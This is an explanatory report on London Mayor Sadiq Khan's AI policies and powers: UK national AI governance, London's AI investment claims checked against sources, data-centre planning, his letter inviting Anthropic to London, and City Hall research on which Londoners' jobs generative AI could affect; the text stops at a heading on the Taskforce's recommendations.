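# The Mayor of London's positions on artificial intelligence and its governance

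## What the Mayor controls and what national government controls

Sadiq Khan, a Labour politician and former human rights lawyer, has been Mayor of London since 2016 and won a third term in May 2024. He promotes the city as a centre for AI companies, warns that AI may destroy jobs there, and says that public bodies should use it only in ways Londoners can trust. In April 2026 he named the chair of his London AI and Jobs Taskforce, which he had set up to study AI's effect on work. In the announcement, Mayor of London's *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox as Chair* (2026), he described his approach as "rooted in realism", by which he meant alert to the perils and enthusiastic about the possibilities. As mayor, he has a fair amount of power to act on these positions in a few areas and almost none in others.

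Parliament created the Greater London Authority (GLA), London's city-wide government, in 1999, and Londoners elected their first mayor the following year. The Mayor holds nearly all of the GLA's executive power. The London Assembly, which has 25 elected members, questions him and examines his decisions, but it can change his budget only with a two-thirds majority, so its influence comes mostly through hearings and reports. "City Hall" is the usual name for the Mayor and the GLA's staff together. The 32 boroughs and the City of London Corporation form the tier below City Hall and run social care, council housing and most day-to-day planning.

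The GLA has only the powers that Parliament has given it. Devolution is the transfer of powers or budgets from national government to a city, region or nation. It has gone much further in Scotland and Wales, whose parliaments make laws of a kind the GLA cannot pass.

### What City Hall can do about AI

The Mayor can act on AI and work most directly by funding adult education. Since 2019 City Hall has controlled London's share of the national adult skills budget, roughly £300 million a year, and within national rules it decides which providers and courses to fund. Khan can therefore pay for AI training without asking a minister. He cannot redesign what Londoners learn before they are 19, because national government oversees schools and sixth forms. It also oversees the apprenticeship system and the Jobcentres that deal with people who have lost work. To fill some of the gap by agreement, he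 launched an Inclusive Talent Strategy in 2025 with London Councils, which represents the boroughs. The Taskforce has since asked for more powers to pass to London.

The Mayor's planning powers give him some say over buildings, including where data centres go. He writes the London Plan, and the boroughs' own plans must broadly conform to it. For the largest schemes, he can order a borough to refuse permission or take the decision himself. But permission generally cannot be refused because of what a data centre's computers are used for, and ministers can call in a big application and decide it themselves.

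The Mayor has the most control over what London's own public bodies buy. He chairs Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs or licenses most of the capital's transport, and appoints its board, so he is ultimately responsible for TfL's choices about AI in stations or on buses. National law determines whether self-driving cars may use the road at all. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) oversees the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, and approves its larger contracts. MOPAC used this power in the decision about Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The Met's Commissioner keeps operational independence, so the Mayor's office can turn down a contract but cannot tell officers how to use a tool in a particular investigation. City Hall also has a voluntary Emerging Technology Charter, a set of principles for introducing new technology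 in London.

The Mayor can promote London without statutory powers. City Hall funds London & Partners, an agency that tries to attract foreign companies and visitors, and Khan can join trade missions and appear at technology festivals.

### What he lacks

The Mayor cannot license an AI developer, inspect its models or order it to withdraw one. Employment law is national, so Khan cannot require a bank in Canary Wharf to consult its staff before automating their work, or to keep hiring graduates. Data protection law is also national, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces it against City Hall as well as companies. The Mayor can raise money by adding to council tax bills, keeping a share of business rates, setting fares, and charging drivers and property developers, but the Treasury controls income tax, corporation tax and National Insurance. Only the chancellor could therefore tax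 automation or give tax relief to firms that retrain their workers.

The Mayor has to persuade others to act on all of this, and he started early. On 10 June 2019, while the Conservative Party was choosing a successor to Theresa May as prime minister, Khan spoke at CogX, an AI event held on the opening day of London Tech Week. In a press notice, Mayor of London's *Sadiq Khan* (2019), City Hall published the remarks he expected to make. He argued that Britain should have been much further ahead in using AI and in preparing the public for it. He blamed Brexit for "draining central government resource and attention" from the subject, and called on the next prime minister to give AI the attention it deserved.

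The charge about Brexit was arguable. May's government had published an AI Sector Deal in 2018 and set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, though neither came close to the national debate Khan had in mind. He said it must "ultimately fall to government", working with technology businesses, to steer AI towards "augmenting, not replacing human thought and endeavour". London's part was to lead by example and "tread extremely carefully" with AI in city services. In the released text, Khan calls for attention to AI but names no law he wanted passed or power he wanted for himself, and he doesn't say what a government should do if companies find replacing people cheaper than augmenting them.

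### National policy from Bletchley Park to December 2026

Boris Johnson won that contest, and his government published a National AI Strategy in 2021. Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north-west of London. About 150 national leaders, ministers, academics and representatives of AI companies and civil society groups attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The agenda centred on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and participants identified misuse, loss of human control and sudden leaps in capability as especially pressing concerns.

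The countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised these risks and committed signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of them. The ministers' written statement to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), puts the number of signatories at 28 governments. Ministers also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a report on the state of the science, and launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and do research. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. All of this was voluntary, and several participants suggested at the time that such commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". In Britain, that question was still open three years later.

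Most of what the summit dealt with is outside a city's control. States and a handful of companies have to work out how dangerous the next generation of models might be, who should examine them before release and what developers should publish about their precautions. A city gets involved later, when a police force is offered software or an office worker whose job has changed needs training. These responsibilities overlap, though. According to the UK government's record, participants discussed testing AI in deployment as well as in development, because some risks depend on where a system is used. They also raised bias and inequality as harms already happening. A city government that buys AI systems has to deal with those risks, whatever the summits decide about frontier models.

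Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, moved the emphasis towards growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations, including much more public computing capacity, "AI growth zones" where data centres would get faster planning decisions and access to power, and wider use of AI in public services. A month later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2026, in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) announced a commitment to buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips and reported that 1.7 million workers had received AI training, against a target of 7.5 million by 2030. National government does the same things as the Mayor (courting companies, training workers, buying technology) but on a larger scale, and the chip purchase alone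 costs more than City Hall's annual budget for adult education.

Starmer resigned soon afterwards. Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026) and was still prime minister in December. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so there is no longer a technology secretary. Liz Kendall, the last to hold the post, left the government (Young, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary, with science added to his brief (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan was promoted, becoming the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026).

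Responsibility for AI policy is harder to place because it is now split among three departments. According to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the AI Security Institute went to a new department around the prime minister, AI adoption and frontier technology went to the business department, and the government's AI incubator went to the culture department. Ball doubted that the minister nominally in charge would oversee much of it from day to day. City Hall presumably now has three departments to lobby instead of one. But Burnham is a former mayor of Greater Manchester, and Ball lists devolving power to the regions among Burnham's priorities. That could help a mayor who wants more control over skills or employment support, although the promise may not extend to London.

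Britain has no general AI law. Existing law on data protection, discrimination and online safety applies to AI, and ministers have legislated against particular abuses, such as using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, sets out a gap in the law for the most capable models. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, depends on companies' cooperation and has no statutory right to see a model before release. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the state lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Nobody in Britain therefore holds most of the powers over developers that Khan lacks.

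Ministers have sent mixed signals about changing this. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) argued in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier under the amendment if, say, a British energy company used its model, and that ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Even on that reading, the amendment is a cyber security power and falls well short of a general AI law.

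Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that nations should rally behind that principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). By early December, the government had decided to seek agreement on common safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before bringing in a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

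Reynolds was blunter on the BBC on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he rejected calls for compulsory independent testing because the leading developers are in the United States and China and might keep their technology from a country that regulated alone. According to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026), a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union, which does have an AI law. Those figures suggest limited disruption rather than a cut-off, though the affected releases could include the most important models.

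If Reynolds is right about the country, his argument applies even more strongly to London, which has no prospect of setting terms for the companies that build frontier models. But his reasoning concerns rules for developers, and public bodies still have to decide carefully which systems to buy and how to use them. Those decisions don't require a treaty, and the Mayor makes many of them in London.

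### Working with other cities

Khan has also turned to other mayors. In March 2019 London joined New York, Barcelona and Amsterdam in the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, which commits its members to develop common frameworks and a better understanding of citizens' digital rights, according to the Mayor of London's notes to the CogX speech. A second channel, a mayors' forum on AI run from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, opened in 2026. Khan also uses more general gatherings, and confirmed the Taskforce's chair in Madrid at Bloomberg CityLab, an annual meeting of city leaders.

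Through these bodies, a transport authority about to buy a system can ask another what went wrong with it, and several large customers asking for the same contract terms may get further than one. None of these bodies can make law or compel a developer to do anything, and joining one does not give a city the powers that other members have at home. New York City's legislature, for example, passed a law in 2021 requiring employers to commission a bias audit before they use automated tools to screen job applicants. Neither the Mayor nor the London Assembly could impose such a rule on London's employers.

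## Promoting London as a centre for AI companies

City Hall does most of its promotion through London & Partners, a not-for-profit company that gets half its money from the GLA and the rest from sources including its own commercial ventures. The agency also publishes the kind of investment figures Khan quotes in speeches. Its strategy comes from the London Growth Plan, a ten-year plan published in 2025 that aims to raise the city's productivity. In the agency's *London Hits All-Time High for Venture Capital Investment into AI in 2024*, its chief executive, Laura Citron, said AI and life sciences would be at the heart of the plan. Khan makes his own pitch mostly in June, at London Tech Week and SXSW London, a technology and arts festival that began in 2025.

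The effect of this promotion is hard to judge. The Mayor of London's *London set for ‘biggest ever’ month for business* (2025) credits the Mayor and the agency with securing more than £677 million through trade and investment in one financial year, but some of those companies would presumably have come anyway. A table in London & Partners' *London Leading Global City for AI Businesses to Grow* ranks cities by how many companies from each have made AI-related foreign investments since 2021. London comes first with 75, ahead of New York with 69, but this shows London firms expanding abroad rather than foreign firms arriving.

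### Counting the companies

City Hall commissioned its first count of London's AI suppliers from CognitionX, which sold access to AI experts and so had some interest in the sector looking large. Allott, Endsor and colleagues, in *London*, found 758 suppliers in the city, 645 of them headquartered there, and put the total at double that of Paris and Berlin combined. The report came out on 11 June 2018, according to London & Partners' *London named Artificial Intelligence (AI) capital of Europe by new report* (2018).

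CognitionX built its list from its own datasets and checked it against public information. It counted any company that sold at least one product using AI "to some degree", whatever else the company sold, and included borderline cases and research organisations with nothing to sell. ITPro's *Mayor of London hails capital's AI firms* described AI as central to the business models of all 758, which CognitionX's definition didn't require.

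By 2 June 2025, when Khan opened the first SXSW London, his figure for AI companies in London had become "over 3,100", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan pitches London as AI hub despite sector concerns*. Press reports of the speech give no source for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with official data. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found 5,862 AI companies in the UK in 2024. A Cambridge study, *Code, capital, and clusters* (2026), puts London's share of British AI firms at 41.3%, which would give the city about 2,400. When Khan spoke, the latest official UK total was 3,713, for 2023, and 41.3% of that is about 1,500.

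The Mayor's figure is closer to the 3,170 companies that the government counted across the UK in 2022. Someone may have mistaken a national number for a London one, or City Hall may have used a commercial database with broader criteria than the government's.

The figures 758 and 3,100 are not a sound basis for calculating a growth rate. The sector has certainly grown, however. The government's study used broadly the same method for three years, and its national total rose by 85% between 2022 and 2024. The study excludes companies that only use AI made by others, but includes large businesses for which AI is a sideline. According to the study, some of the growth in AI revenue is relabelling, where a company starts to call its data analytics AI.

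### More than Paris, Stockholm and Berlin?

Khan also told the 2025 festival that London attracts more technology investment than Paris, Stockholm and Berlin combined. The claim probably comes from London & Partners' *London’s Climate Tech Startups Raised All-Time-High Levels of Venture Capital Investment*, which used data from Dealroom, a Dutch firm that tracks startups. The agency said, more cautiously, that London's startups had raised "almost as much" in 2023 as those in the other three cities.

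Dealroom's figures for 2024 are spread across several publications. UKTN's *Paris overtakes London in tech valuations for the first time* (2025) gives the totals for London and Paris. *Cambridge VC investment surges to $2.3 billion as science-led innovation abounds*, from Founders at the University of Cambridge, gives the totals for Stockholm and Berlin, but misprints Berlin's billions as millions. The London Standard published figures for the first half of the year.

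| Money raised, $ billion | London | Paris | Stockholm | Berlin | The three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| January to June 2024 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 6.95 |
| 2024 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 12.5 |

On these numbers London was level with the other three or slightly behind. However, UKTN attributes the $7.8 billion to "French tech companies", so the figure may cover more than Paris, and Khan would be right about 2024 if Paris alone raised less than $6.6 billion. City AM's *UK sweeps a third of European tech funding in 2024* gives Paris much less for the first half of that year, £2.4 billion against London's £5.3 billion, which would put London ahead. Khan could safely have said that London raised "about as much as" the other three, which would still have been impressive.

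London raised more than any other single European city in each of these periods. According to London & Partners, its AI companies raised $3.5 billion in 2024, compared with $2.4 billion in Paris. But about two weeks before Khan's speech, Dealroom's annual index ranked Paris above London for the first time. City AM's *London loses Europe tech crown to Paris* attributes this to how fast companies gain value, which the index also measures. The value of Paris's technology firms had grown just over fivefold since 2017, compared with 4.2 times for London's.

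London regained first place from Paris in Dealroom's ranking of European tech cities in May 2026. Reuters' *London reclaims top European tech spot from Paris, Dealroom says* (2026) reported that London companies had raised $17.7 billion in 2025 and that the city had 138 "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion. Tech.eu's *London topples Paris to regain European tech top spot* (2026) reported that AI investment had risen from $3.9 billion to $7 billion. EY's *London tops Europe for tech investment as UK leads digital FDI* (2026) also ranked London first, with 85 foreign technology projects in 2025, though the count doesn't measure the projects' size. London lost and regained first place in Dealroom's ranking within a year, under the same mayor and with the same agency promoting it, which suggests that the ranking depends much more on companies' fortunes than on City Hall's actions.

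### What the critics said in 2025

City AM contrasted Khan's 2025 speech with three pieces of bad news. Builder AI, one of London's best-known AI unicorns, had collapsed. Deliveroo, the food delivery company, had agreed to sell itself to its larger American rival DoorDash. Revolut, a financial technology company, had chosen Paris as its base for expanding in continental Europe.

These cases don't all count equally against him. Revolut kept its London headquarters, and it needed an EU base regardless of what London offered, because a British banking licence no longer covers the EU after Brexit. Builder AI was only one company, but its failure is awkward for the promoters. *Plug into London for AI*, Grow London's pitch to AI firms, lists it among the city's investment successes because of the money it had raised, which turned out to be a poor indicator of its health.

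The sale of Deliveroo, which isn't mainly an AI company, fits a complaint that AI investors also make. Interviewees in the UK government's sector study said that Britain is very good at starting companies but short of the capital to make them large. In the study's survey, 53% of respondents said that access to equity investment had significantly affected their ability to meet their goals. The record funding of 2025 weakens this complaint, but companies can raise a lot of money and still end up with foreign owners.

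The complaint about immigration is well supported. Applications for skilled worker visas fell by 20% in a year after ministers raised fees and salary thresholds, and an investor told City AM that the system was "still too slow and too costly". Chris Erven, who co-founded a quantum security company, said that startups need product managers and ordinary developers as well as star engineers. London has a lot to lose, since Allott and colleagues found in 2018 that 43% of its AI suppliers had a founder who was not a UK national. But ministers set the visa rules, and Khan agrees with the critics.

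### June 2026: American politics and small firms

When he opened SXSW London on 1 June 2026, the Mayor of London said that the city's startups had received more than a third of European equity funding in the first quarter and more than half of the funding in AI. He called the world's problems, including AI's impacts, "as dizzying as they are dangerous", but said that London was "busy writing" the future.

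A week later, at London Tech Week, he argued that people and money were moving to London because of American politics. In City AM's *‘We’ve got lots of things going for us America doesn’t’*, Khan pointed to uncertainty over tariffs and a harsher climate for international researchers under Donald Trump. He said "big numbers of Americans" were coming to study, live and invest, but gave no figures. The chipmaker AMD had just pledged $2 billion over five years, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding in London. These commitments don't show that politics was the reason, and investors in EY's survey pointed to Britain's skills and capital. Khan also conceded that talent "is very mobile" and could choose Lisbon or Milan, which is why he wanted a "sophisticated immigration policy".

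Khan called himself an "AI realist" and said he didn't expect AI to replace people. This was much calmer than his Mansion House speech that January, which Ranger criticised in *Sadiq Khan’s AI fearmongering will set London back* for making the city look anxious to investors. His worry was that too few businesses were using AI. *Mayor unveils £12m AI support package to help London’s small businesses* (Mayor of London, 2026) sets out his response, a programme worth £4 million a year for three years. The programme offers small and medium-sized firms AI readiness assessments, expert mentoring, workshops and tailored advice. London & Partners developed it in consultation with the Taskforce.

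City Hall's baseline is that only 16% of small firms use AI. The figure comes from national government research, so it is at best a rough guide to London. The announcement also cites average productivity gains of more than 35% among small firms that adopt AI. The firms reported those gains themselves, and early adopters are probably the firms with the most to gain.

London has about one million small and medium-sized firms, so the budget comes to £12 for each, or £4 a year. Most will never take part. Grow London Local, City Hall's existing support service, has helped more than 40,000 entrepreneurs, and if the AI programme reached that many, it could spend £300 on each. That might pay for a workshop and some advice, but not for staff to cover for those in training. Khan named lack of time as the obstacle: "How do you free up your only other member of staff to go training?" Impartial advice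 may still help. Tacita Small, who runs a small human resources company, said in City Hall's announcement that her biggest barrier was knowing whom to trust in a market that "feels like a gold rush". The announcement sets no target for how many firms should be using AI by the end of the programme, which will make the results hard to judge.

### The letter to Anthropic

Khan made his most direct approach to a company in March 2026. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, had refused to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of its technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to autonomous military targeting. The department insisted on using the technology "for all lawful purposes". It argued that the uses Amodei feared would be illegal and that it had no plans for them.

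The talks broke down and Anthropic lost its contract. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated it a "supply chain risk", which restricts how other military suppliers can work with it. No American company had received that label before. Amodei said he would challenge it in court.

Khan wrote to Amodei that he found the government's behaviour "extremely concerning" and saw it as "a clear attempt to intimidate and punish Anthropic", according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. He praised the company's "steadfastness" and its approach to safety and governance. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* quotes him as writing that London could offer a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment" for AI of the kind Anthropic makes. He asked to meet Amodei on his next visit, to hear what safeguards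 he thought AI needed and to discuss how City Hall could help the company expand. He also wanted to discuss AI training for Londoners as other jobs disappear, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan tries to lure Anthropic to London after Trump fallout*. Reports of the letter do not mention any offer of money, a building or tax relief.

A White House spokesperson answered that the administration would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. City Hall said it had spoken to senior leaders at Anthropic that week.

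In his letter, Khan treats Anthropic's limits on its own product as a reason to want the company in London, and offers the city as a place where no government will punish it for keeping them. He had come close to this argument before. The 2018 report he commissioned said that expertise in AI ethics could give London's firms a competitive advantage, and at SXSW London in 2025 he said that the "moral dimension" of new technology should have equal weight with market considerations (Jackson, 2025, *AI Future Debated Among Global and Tech Leaders at First SXSW London*). "People want certainty," he told City AM in June 2026, meaning they want to know what the rules are.

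Khan can't guarantee any of this, because national government decides what Britain's armed forces and intelligence agencies ask of their suppliers. It could make the same demands that Anthropic refused in Washington. London's public bodies can also be difficult customers for American companies, as when City Hall refused Palantir's police contract.

Anthropic did announce an expansion in April 2026, with a new office for 800 people in the Knowledge Quarter, the area around King's Cross where Google DeepMind is based. It had just over 200 staff in London at the time, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Pip White, who runs the company's business in northern Europe, credited Britain's AI talent and "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety", as quoted in Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*. Her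 point about institutions is close to Khan's pitch, though it fits the national AI Security Institute at least as well as City Hall.

The national government seems to have been courting the company too. GMT8 Press' *After OpenAI announced its first permanent office in London* (2026) says the expansion followed "active lobbying" by the British government, but it gives no details and is a weak source for the claim.

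The letter probably made little difference. Anthropic had opened its London office in 2023 and, before the dispute, had announced more than 100 new European jobs, mainly in Dublin and London. The letter came only about six weeks before the office announcement, which is little time to find and agree an office of that size. OpenAI, the best comparison, also chose to expand in London at about the same time. It had signed its own contract with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's fell through, so it had no such dispute to escape.

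### Data centres and the power supply

AI companies also need computing power, but the electricity grid limits how much London can provide. On 10 June 2026 Khan said he wanted London to lead the world in low-emission data centres. The Mayor of London's announcement, *Mayor sets ambition for London to be global leader* (2026), accompanied a study by the engineering consultants Buro Happold, which found that the city's 99 data centres draw about 760 megawatts at peak, as much as 750,000 homes. Developers waiting for a grid connection have asked for around ten times as much power as existing sites use. Baxtel puts the queue at nearly 10 gigawatts and notes that the study leaves out Slough, just west of London, which has Europe's largest cluster. Some of those projects will never go ahead, since developers can join the queue well before they are sure they will build.

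Khan proposed bringing boroughs, energy companies, developers and universities together to plan this growth, starting with a meeting at City Hall. He wants London to test ways of using less energy and reusing waste heat. At Old Oak and Park Royal in west London, a planned network would pipe heat from data centres to homes and businesses.

In December 2025 the London Assembly's planning committee demanded a separate data centre policy in the next London Plan, and suggested that several housing schemes in west London had stalled because data centres had taken all the available grid capacity, according to Fitzrovia News' *Data centre policy to be in new London Plan* (2026). The Assembly's environment committee later heard that data centre construction was "undermining" the Mayor's climate goals. Khan agreed to include a policy and has since published the draft plan. Savills, a property company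 with clients who want to build, has the opposite concern to the Assembly. Its *Data centres* accepts that the draft recognises the need for data centres but questions whether it addresses the scale of that need.

Planning policy can steer new schemes towards suitable sites and call for heat reuse, but it cannot add capacity to the grid. National Grid says it will invest nearly £3 billion in London's network over five years, and Khan has had to ask ministers to deal with the queue for grid connections.

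It's also unclear how many data centres London needs. City Hall calls their growth "critical" to the city's position in AI, and some customers, such as banks, want computers close by. But a company in King's Cross can train its models on machines hundreds of miles away. According to Microsoft, at the same London Tech Week Starmer presented a data centre in a former soap factory in Warrington, in north-west England, as a model of what AI investment could do for old industrial towns. Sites like that could provide computing power to London's AI companies without competing with the capital's housing for electricity.

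## Warnings about jobs, and the policies that followed

### The Mansion House speech

Khan gave his starkest warning about AI on 15 January 2026, at the annual London government dinner at Mansion House. He said that if nobody took urgent action, AI could bring a "new era of mass unemployment" and become a "weapon of mass destruction of jobs". Several headlines left out the condition about urgent action. Khan also said that AI, used responsibly, could improve public services and "turbocharge productivity".

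The Mayor of London argued that the capital was especially exposed to AI because so many Londoners do office work in finance, professional services and the creative industries. He expected entry-level jobs to go first, and said leaders had a "moral" duty to make sure AI helped workers. On social media he called the coming impact "seismic", according to Computer Weekly's *Mayor of London Sadiq Khan calls for urgent action*.

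Khan wanted governments to regulate AI faster than they had regulated social media. Britain did not pass its Online Safety Act until 2023, when Facebook was nearly 20 years old. He himself could promise only a taskforce on AI and jobs, and free AI training for Londoners.

Kulveer Ranger, who worked for Boris Johnson when Johnson was Mayor, accepted that preparing people for change was sensible but objected that Khan would put investors off by presenting AI mainly as a threat. The expansions AI companies have announced since then do not support his prediction. Investors presumably care more about staff and customers than about a mayor's tone.

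Richard Brown, who writes about London's government, doubted instead whether a city can control the technology at all. City Hall can't, because it has few powers over developers and employers. Khan's case for acting locally therefore depends on whether City Hall can do something useful about the effects, which requires knowing who is likely to feel them.

### Which jobs AI could change

GLA Economics, City Hall's economic research unit, published its estimate in April. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, measured "exposure", meaning how far the tasks in an occupation match what generative AI can do. (Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request.)

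The scores came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, which started with about 30,000 work tasks. Workers judged how well AI could do some of them in a real workplace, and experts reviewed their answers. Two language models then scored the remaining tasks, using the reviewed ones as a guide. The ILO averaged the scores for each occupation and measured how much they varied between tasks. An occupation goes into Level 4 if nearly all its tasks score highly, and into Level 1 if its average is low but a few tasks score highly. Dwan-O'Reilly matched the ILO's occupations to British job categories and counted how many people do each job in London.

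| Exposure | Share of workers | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 (highest) | 6% | 313,000 | Clerks, bookkeepers |
| Level 3 | 14% | 748,000 | Accountants, software developers |
| Level 2 | 19% | about 970,000 | Management consultants, marketing professionals |
| Level 1 | 7% | about 350,000 | Sales assistants, laboratory technicians |
| Limited | 54% | about 2.8 million | Care workers, carpenters |

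Dwan-O'Reilly's figures imply a workforce of about 5.2 million, and the last three numbers are calculated from that total. He counted people by where they work, so the total includes commuters who live outside London.

Levels 1 to 4 cover 46% of London's workers, or almost 2.4 million people, compared with 38% across the UK. The difference comes from London's mix of industries. In both finance and information technology, 77% of London's workers are in exposed occupations. Workers aged 16 to 29 are also more exposed than average, at 52%.

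The 46% figure is easy to misread because it includes sales assistants and others in Level 1, whose jobs consist mostly of things AI can't do. City Hall's July summary of the research, GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026), described all 2.4 million as working in occupations where AI could automate "a significant share of existing tasks". Dwan-O'Reilly had written only "a share", which is more accurate. Levels 3 and 4 are a better guide to where large changes could come. They cover about 1.06 million people, a fifth of the workforce.

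Even for those people, exposure does not predict what will happen to their jobs. Suppose AI lets an accountant finish a report in half the time. Her firm might cut its prices and win enough new clients to need more accountants, or it might keep the same number of clients and hire one fewer trainee. Her exposure score is the same in both cases because it measures what the technology could do, not what employers and customers will decide.

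The scores are also out of date. They reflect what AI could do in 2024 and early 2025, and the best systems are now far more capable, so the same exercise today would probably produce a higher figure. Dwan-O'Reilly expected progress to change the size and speed of the effects more than the ranking of occupations. The ILO also scores whole occupations, so a trainee and a senior partner in the same profession get the same number. This matters for Khan's argument because the study can't show directly whether entry-level jobs are in more danger than others.

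### Who could cope with a change

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, added a measure of how well people could adapt. City Hall gave it a grant for the work, according to IFOW's *Mayor of London accepts all AI and Jobs Taskforce recommendations*. IFOW's founding director, Anna Thomas, was also the Taskforce's deputy chair, so the research was not entirely independent of the recommendations.

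"Adaptive capacity" combines four things about the workers in an occupation: their savings, their age, whether their skills would transfer to other jobs, and whether there are other suitable jobs nearby. A well-paid software developer who is highly exposed to AI may still find other work quickly, while a payroll clerk in her late fifties with little savings may not.

GLA Economics reported that just over half of London's employment is in occupations with relatively high exposure to AI and above-average capacity to adapt. About 600,000 people are in occupations with higher exposure and lower capacity to adapt. They mostly do clerical and administrative work for less than average London pay, and women hold two-thirds of these roles, according to IFOW. If IFOW used the same workforce total as Dwan-O'Reilly, these 600,000 people make up between 11% and 12% of it.

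The 600,000 figure estimates how many people would have the fewest options if AI changed their work, and is not a prediction of redundancies. This makes it the most useful of these numbers for deciding whom to help. IFOW's two groups together make up more than 60% of employment, well above 46%, so it must have used a different threshold for high exposure. The 600,000 are therefore not simply a part of the 2.4 million.

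Transport workers have low exposure to generative AI, but IFOW found that they have fewer transferable skills and fewer alternatives than average. It judged transport among the most vulnerable of the sectors it examined, mainly because of driverless vehicles and other automation that may arrive later.

### Are employers already hiring fewer juniors?

Many of the people City Hall consulted shared Khan's concern about entry-level work. In 21 consultations with 182 people from 144 organisations, they raised the loss of junior roles more consistently than any other worry. Some described a "hidden labour market contraction", in which firms freeze recruitment or leave posts empty instead of making people redundant. Official employment figures might miss this for some time.

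By contrast, IFOW's survey of employers found that entry-level hiring was broadly stable, and that firms that had adopted AI were not clearly more likely to have cut it. Among firms that reported a change, more had created entry-level roles than had removed them.

The employer survey deserves more weight than the consultations because a hiring freeze should show up when researchers ask employers about hiring. Many of the people consulted were describing a trend across the economy rather than their own organisation's records, and they acknowledged that other economic pressures also affected recruitment. But an employer survey won't capture everything. IFOW found that freelance graphic designers, writers and photographers were losing commissions, which don't count as redundancies.

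*Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs* (Jaffer, 2026) reports evidence that Lizzie Crowley of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources staff, gave to the London Assembly in November. She cited a survey of more than 2,000 senior decision-makers, in which 40% expected to reduce early-career recruitment over the next three years and 27% expected to increase it. Crowley stressed that the survey measured sentiment, not the number of jobs. A large firm planning a small cut counts the same as a small firm planning a large one.

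IFOW's more worrying finding is that the routes from junior roles into established professional work appeared to be narrowing in every sector it examined, most of all in finance and law. Law firms and banks have traditionally given trainees the research, drafting and document review, and trainees learn to judge good work by doing a lot of it. Advanced AI models raised productivity on some legal tasks by between 50% and 130%. A law firm that gives those tasks to AI could keep hiring trainees without giving them enough practice to become lawyers.

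### Khan's change of tone

The Taskforce reported on 21 July that an AI "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable. Its chair, Martha Lane-Fox, expected "a quieter drift" towards fewer entry-level roles and more inequality. In *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (Mayor of London, 2026), Khan complained that the debate had become too polarised between people who claimed AI would solve everything and those who predicted mass unemployment. He said "neither view helps Londoners prepare for the future".

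In July he spoke as though only other people had been making alarming predictions, but he had raised the prospect of mass unemployment himself in January. His July remarks don't strictly contradict that warning, which was about what would happen if nobody acted. He had also already softened it by April, when, according to LBC, he spoke of "significant harm" to the labour market from "a hands-off approach". The evidence City Hall had gathered by July gave him good reason to be calmer, as it showed AI changing tasks much more than destroying jobs.

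The January warning is also hard to test because it is conditional. If mass unemployment never comes, Khan can say that action prevented it, even if London was never heading for it.

### The Taskforce's recommendations

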